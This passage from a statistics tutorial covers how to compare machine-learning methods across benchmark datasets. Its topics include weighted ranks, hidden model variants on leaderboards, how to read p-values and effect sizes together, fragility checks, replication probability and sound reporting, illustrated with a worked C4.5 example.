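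*MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) keeps the average ranks but multiplies each rank by a weight that grows as a method's score approaches the worst on that dataset. In one of the paper's scenarios, method A beats method B 0.95 to 0.50 on 20 datasets and loses 0.94 to 0.95 on another 20, while a third method always scores 0.30. A and B both have an ordinary average rank of 1.5. Their weighted ranks are about 1.5 for A and 3.75 for B, which reflects the size of A's wins.

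The weights still depend on which methods are in the pool. Adding a fourth method that always scores zero moves B further from the bottom and improves its weighted rank from 3.75 to 2.4, even though B's own scores don't change.

### Variants and metrics that go unreported

The corrections so far adjust only for the tests reported in the paper. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of B, all exactly as good as A, and publishes only the best one. The paper then contains a single test, so readers can't tell that a correction is needed. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one version beats A significantly is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22 percent. With 27 versions it is about 50 percent.

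*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a few providers tested many private versions of their language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and published only the highest scorer. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Meta tested 27 versions before one Llama 4 release.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues agree that a proper correction would count every version a researcher tried and discarded, but they consider this infeasible and take it as a further reason not to correct at all. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead stopped being significant.

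The threshold depends on how alike the versions are. Ten near copies get the same questions wrong, so the best of them scores hardly better than any other, while the best of ten very different versions can lead by more through luck alone. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related versions needed the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. An outsider cannot observe the similarity, so their method gives a curve instead of a single number.

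They applied it to 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the next one down. Only three were significant even before adjusting for hidden versions. The third-ranked model's lead would no longer be supported if its developer had privately tried three or more versions. Hidden selection therefore mattered less there than the fact that most neighbouring models were too close to tell apart.

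Researchers, unlike outside auditors, know how many versions they tried and can report the number. Better still, they can choose the final version on one group of datasets and run the signed-rank test on another, which removes the need to correct for the number of versions tried.

Scoring variants on several metrics also multiplies the number of tests. Two equally good variants scored on five independent metrics have a 23 percent chance of differing significantly on at least one at the 5 percent level. Real metrics such as accuracy and AUC are correlated, so the chance is lower but still above 5 percent. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalysed a published benchmark study and showed that the ranking of its methods varied with design and analysis choices.

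The right correction depends on the claim. If a paper claims that B beats A on at least one of five metrics, the five tests need Holm's correction. If it claims that B beats A on all five, each test can use 0.05, because the paper would make this claim falsely only if a test came out significant on a metric where B has no real advantage. A researcher who names one main metric before the experiment doesn't need to correct for the others, as long as the paper's claim rests on that metric alone.

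## Reading the p-value and the effect size together

Every comparison produces a p-value and an effect size. The p-value can be above or below the significance threshold, and the effect can be large or negligible, so there are four combinations to interpret.

### Significant, with a large effect

Across the 14 datasets, with the two ties dropped, the exact p-value is 0.0073 and the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is 0.83. We can reasonably conclude that tuning m tends to raise the AUC on datasets like these. The result doesn't show that the gain is large in practice, because a mean gain of 0.0155 AUC may or may not justify the extra training.

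A rank-biserial correlation of 1 is just as easy to overread. Money-Kyrle and colleagues report correlations of 1.00 in favour of their pre-trained network on most of one group of drug-property tasks, scored by R², the share of variation that a model explains. On those tasks, the network won on every repeat of the cross-validation, but the margins could have been large or small. When scored by mean absolute percentage error, a network without pre-training did significantly better on three of the same tasks.

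### Significant, with a negligible effect

When the p-value and the effect size are both small, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the difference may be too small or too irregular to matter. With 200 datasets, a rank-biserial correlation of only 0.2 gives a p-value of 0.014. On one task with 200 repeats of cross-validation, Money-Kyrle and colleagues found a significant advantage with a correlation of 0.301, which means the better model's wins made up only 65 percent of the rank sum.

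With 20 or fewer datasets, any significant result has a rank-biserial correlation of at least 0.5. A study of that size that reports a significant but negligible effect must therefore be using another measure. If that measure is unpaired, like Cliff's delta, a low value doesn't show that the gain is trivial, and the gain in score units is a better guide.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* describes a hypothetical reviewer who objects to a paper that reports p < 0.001 for an improvement of 0.3 percent. It recommends stating the gain and its interval first and the p-value last.

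### Not significant, with a large effect

A large effect size with a non-significant p-value is common when there are few datasets. The five invented differences from earlier (+0.010, −0.015, +0.020, +0.030 and +0.040) have a rank-biserial correlation of 0.73 and a p-value of 0.19. Their mean is 0.017, with a 95 percent interval from −0.009 to 0.043. B could be slightly worse than A or better by 0.04, and five datasets are too few to tell which.

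It would be wrong to report either "no difference" or a large improvement. Two equally good variants would produce a correlation at least this far from zero 19 percent of the time. For an unresolved comparison like this, Demšar recommends writing that "the experimental data is not sufficient to reach any conclusion". More datasets might resolve the comparison. A correlation of 0.73 would be significant with ten datasets, but it could easily change as datasets are added.

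### Not significant, with a negligible effect

Two variants can perform differently on individual datasets even when the p-value is high and the effect size is close to zero. Suppose B's differences on eight datasets are +0.030, −0.028, −0.015, +0.012, +0.006, −0.004, +0.002 and −0.001. The rank sums are 19 and 17, the correlation is 0.06 and the p-value is 0.95.

The mean difference is almost zero, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.014 to 0.015. If a difference of 0.01 matters, the results do not rule out a gain or loss of that size. With differences this variable, a t-test on eight datasets would fail to detect a true gain of 0.01 about seven times in ten.

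If all eight differences were divided by ten, the ranks, the rank-biserial correlation and the p-value would stay the same, so neither of those two statistics could distinguish this second study from the first. The interval could, because it would shrink to between −0.0014 and 0.0015. If the researcher had set a margin of 0.01 in advance, the second study would support a claim of practical equality.

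### Three checks on ten leaderboards

Oh measured how often a model with a better average also has other evidence in its favour. The data come from ten public rankings based on seven benchmarks. TabArena, a benchmark of tabular data, supplies three of the rankings, and the forecasting benchmark TSFM-Bench supplies two. For each ranking, Oh took the 20 models with the best mean scores, or 14 for forecasting, and compared every pair, which gives 190 pairs per ranking, or 91 for forecasting. Oh counted the model with the better mean as the winner and applied three checks to it.

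- The paired d (d_z) must exceed 0.2.
- The win rate, which is the share of datasets on which the winner is ahead, must exceed 0.6. Ties do not count as wins.
- The breakdown point must exceed 0.2. To find it, remove datasets one at a time, starting with the winner's best, until the other model has an equal or better mean. The breakdown point is the share of datasets removed.

On the 14 datasets, B has a d of 0.76 and a win rate of 10/14, or 0.71. Removing B's seven largest gains leaves it slightly ahead on average, but removing the eighth as well puts A ahead. The breakdown point is therefore 8/14, or 0.57, and B passes all three checks.

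The table shows the percentage of pairs with a signed-rank p-value below 0.05, the percentage that fail each check, and the percentage that fail at least one.

| Ranking | Units | p < 0.05 | Fail d | Fail win rate | Fail breakdown | Fail any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 74.7 | 23.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 39.5 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 49.5 | 21.6 | 39.5 | 35.8 | 44.2 |
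| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 8.9 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 45.8 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 64.2 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 40.5 | 42.1 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 35.8 | 21.6 | 34.2 | 47.4 | 53.7 |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 43.7 | 27.9 | 37.9 | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 7.4 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 51.6 | 58.9 |
| TabArena, regression | 13 | 38.4 | 3.2 | 46.8 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
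| Forecasting, absolute error | 72 | 58.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 57.1 | 61.5 |
| Forecasting, squared error | 72 | 64.8 | 54.9 | 60.4 | 74.7 | 74.7 |

Over all 1,702 pairs, 52 percent fail at least one check and 43 percent have a p-value below 0.05. On HELM MMLU, the two percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 14 percent of pairs must have a p-value below 0.05 and still fail a check. For forecasting by squared error, at least 40 percent do.

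Open ASR has the opposite problem. More than half of its pairs pass all three checks, but only 8.9 percent are significant, so at least 45 percent pass every check without reaching significance. With eight datasets, a result is significant only if the smaller rank sum is 3 or less, and few pairs of good speech recognisers differ that consistently.

Squared error gives large errors extra weight, so one unusual dataset can decide the average. The model with the better mean squared error wins on only 54 percent of forecasting units on average. The reported percentages do not show the direction of the test, so some significant results may favour the model with the worse mean. In the earlier example with 18 small gains and two collapses, the signed-rank test favoured B with a p-value of 0.012, although A had the better mean. A won on only two of 20 datasets, with a d of 0.07 and a breakdown point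 of 0.05, and would fail all three checks.

Weak leads are most common among the best models. On HELM MMLU, 53 percent of pairs among the top ten models fail a check, compared with 39 percent among the top 20 and 20 percent among the top 60.

### How much the three checks can show

Oh's thresholds are conventions too. Cohen set 0.2 as the d for a small effect when comparing separate groups, but Oh applies it to the paired form, which makes the check easier to pass when the models' scores are highly correlated. On the 14 datasets, the unpaired d is 0.10, so B would fail the check with that version.

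Oh reports that relaxing the win-rate threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 changes little. The percentage failing any check falls from 39.5% to 35.3% on HELM MMLU and stays between 35% and 75% on every ranking. The percentage cannot change on the two rankings with eight datasets, because five wins out of eight pass both thresholds and four fail both.

If the differences are normally distributed, all three checks depend only on d. A win rate of 0.6 then corresponds to a d of 0.25, and a breakdown point of 0.2 to a d of 0.35. This makes the breakdown check the strictest of the three, which helps explain why it fails most often on eight of the ten rankings.

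The d threshold does not change with the number of datasets, but the d a t-test needs to reach significance falls from at least 0.84 with eight datasets to 0.27 with 57. Oh drew smaller sets of subjects from HELM MMLU and found that 30 percent of pairs failed a check with seven subjects, compared with 39.5 percent with all 57. Oh concludes that adding tasks does not cure fragility. That is true of these checks, but it is to be expected, since adding tasks lets us measure a small or irregular lead more precisely without making it larger or steadier.

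The breakdown check tests the mean in the worst case, because it removes only the winner's best datasets. In robust statistics, an estimator's breakdown point is the share of the data that can be corrupted before the estimate can become arbitrarily wrong. For the mean, this share is essentially zero, so the usual reading of 0.2 as fragile does not carry over directly to Oh's measure.

As datasets are removed, the signed-rank test's result can also change at a different point from the comparison of means. On the 14 datasets, removing B's three largest gains raises the p-value to 0.059, but B leads on the mean until the eighth removal.

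The 72 units in the forecasting results are 18 datasets, each counted at four forecasting horizons, and Oh treats each horizon as an independent task. Results for the same series at different horizons are probably related, so the percentages of significant pairs are likely too high.

Oh recommends matching the wording to the evidence, for example by writing that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" and giving its win rate and effect size. This advice does not depend on the thresholds, and Oh does not propose the checks as a test that models must pass.

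### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A simpler way to check whether a result depends on one dataset is to remove each dataset in turn and recompute everything. The table shows the results of removing each of the 14 datasets, with ties dropped and exact p-values.

| Left out | p-value | Rank-biserial correlation | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0073 | 0.83 | 0.0155 |
| Lymphography | 0.0146 | 0.80 | 0.0118 |
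| Any one of the next six gains | 0.0146 | 0.80 | 0.0131 to 0.0160 |
| Ionosphere or liver disorders | 0.0107 | 0.83 | 0.0162 |
| Adult | 0.0098 | 0.85 | 0.0163 |
| Lung cancer or mushroom | 0.0073 | 0.83 | 0.0167 |
| Iris | 0.0068 | 0.88 | 0.0171 |
| Breast cancer | 0.0029 | 0.95 | 0.0173 |

B stays significantly ahead in every row, and the correlation never falls below 0.80. The mean is more sensitive and falls by about a quarter without lymphography.

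In the forecasting example with raw errors, from the discussion of skewed differences, a single dataset, by contrast, changes both the p-value and the correlation substantially. B improved on nine datasets and got worse on the tenth, which had by far the largest errors. With all ten, the p-value is 0.084 and the correlation is 0.64. Without the tenth, the p-value is 0.0039 and the correlation is 1. A reader needs to know about that dataset before accepting either result.

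Losing significance after removing one dataset is weaker evidence that the dataset matters in a small study than in a large one. Removing a dataset halves the number of sign patterns, which tends to double the p-value. Suppose B wins on seven of eight datasets and its loss has rank 3, so the p-value is 0.039. Removing any one of the five largest gains raises it to 0.078. No single dataset is responsible, because the study was already close to the threshold. A dataset deserves attention when removing it changes the results much more than removing the others, or when it reverses the direction of the effect.

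If several datasets come from one source, it makes sense to remove them together. For the forecasting rankings, that would mean dropping all four horizons of a dataset at once.

The result on the full set should remain the main one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises researchers to write down any rules for excluding runs beforehand, never to exclude a run because of its score, and to show results with and without the exclusions if they change the headline number. It also notes that crashes are often results themselves. A dataset on which B fails badly may be the most useful one in the study.

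### How often a significant result would recur

Many researchers read a p-value of 0.01 as a 99 percent chance that a repeat would also be significant. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, puts the chance at about 75 percent. Berrar defines replication probability as the chance that an identical experiment on fresh data gives a significant result in the same direction. For the signed-rank test, his estimate is

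replication probability = Φ((z − 1.96) / s)

where z is the size of the test statistic in the first experiment, s is how much the statistic varies between repeats, and Φ is the normal probability used earlier. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z of 1.96, so the estimate is 0.5 whatever the value of s. A result that only just reaches significance is as likely to disappear as to recur.

Berrar tested the formula by comparing two standard classifiers on 20 artificial datasets, with 1,000 repeats in each of 21 settings. In the setting with a typical p-value of 0.0027, about 96 percent of the repeats were significant. With 44 datasets and a typical p-value of 0.0016, 94 percent were significant. He recommends aiming for a p-value of around 0.003 to have a 95 percent chance of replication.

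That recommendation is probably optimistic for benchmark studies. Each repeat drew new cases from the same 20 artificial sources, but another research team would often choose different datasets, which would raise s. If s were 1, a p-value of 0.003 would give a replication probability of 84 percent.

The estimate also treats the first result as accurate, although some first results are lucky. In one setting, 90 of the 1,000 repeats had 18 wins out of 20. Based on any one of those 90, a sign test would seem 99 percent likely to be significant again, but it was significant in only 537 of the 1,000 repeats.

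A single study gives a very uncertain estimate of the chance of a significant win in a repeat. Berrar's 95 percent interval at a p-value of 0.05 runs from 0.025 to 0.975. For the 14 datasets, the formula with an s of 1 gives 0.76, with an interval from 0.11 to above 0.99. The estimate is also uncertain after a non-significant result. If A beats B on 24 of 44 datasets, the p-value is 0.65 and the estimated chance of a significant win for A in a repeat is 9 percent, but it could be as high as 76 percent.

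Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism*, collected results from fields including medicine, economics and ecology. After adjusting for publication bias, they found that the observed direction of a significant result is probably right, but that significance alone does not imply a high probability of replication. If this also holds for model comparisons, a barely significant win is reasonable evidence about which variant is better, but weak evidence that the next study will reach significance.

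### What a sound report contains

A reader needs the following to check a comparison of two variants:

- the number of datasets, how the researcher chose them and whether that was before seeing any results
- both scores on every dataset, averaged over runs, so that readers can recompute the differences
- the gain in units of the score, with an interval
- the number of wins, losses and ties
- the exact p-value, the treatment of zeros, the software version and any correction for multiple tests
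- the name of the effect size, whether it uses the pairs, and the source of the cut-offs for any label

A few sentences can cover much of the statistical method. *Do You Even Need More Data?* uses one paragraph to identify the dataset as the unit of analysis, state the null hypothesis and the test's direction, and specify Holm's correction and two effect sizes.

The interval can be computed from the signed-rank test. For 14 datasets, the largest significant T is 21, so the interval for the pseudomedian runs from the 22nd smallest to the 22nd largest of the 105 pairwise averages. The result is 0.003 to 0.028, close to the t-based interval for the mean. Like the test, this interval assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed.

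Here is a misleading summary of the C4.5 comparison:

> Tuning m significantly outperforms the untuned algorithm on benchmark datasets (p < 0.01), with a large effect.

The numbers behind it are correct, but it omits the size of the gain, the two losses and the number of datasets. A sceptic could use the same scores to write that the effect is "negligible (Cliff's delta = 0.107)", which would be just as misleading. A sound summary is longer:

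> We compared C4.5 with m tuned by cross-validation against C4.5 with m = 0 on 14 two-class datasets from the UCI repository. The table lists both AUCs for each dataset. Tuning raised the AUC on ten datasets, lowered it on two (iris by 0.005 and breast cancer by 0.008) and left two unchanged. The pseudomedian gain was 0.013 AUC (95 percent interval 0.003 to 0.028). An exact two-sided signed-rank test, with the two ties dropped, gave p = 0.0073, and p stayed below 0.015 when we left out any one dataset. The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation was 0.83, or 0.77 with the ties' ranks split between the positive and negative rank sums. Both values exceed 0.474, the usual cut-off for a large Cliff's delta, but nobody has validated that cut-off for paired model comparisons. The interval includes gains below 0.01, so we cannot tell from these data whether tuning justifies 45 extra training runs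 per dataset.

Demšar used these 14 datasets to illustrate the calculation and doesn't give a reason for choosing them, so it is unclear which other datasets the result applies to.
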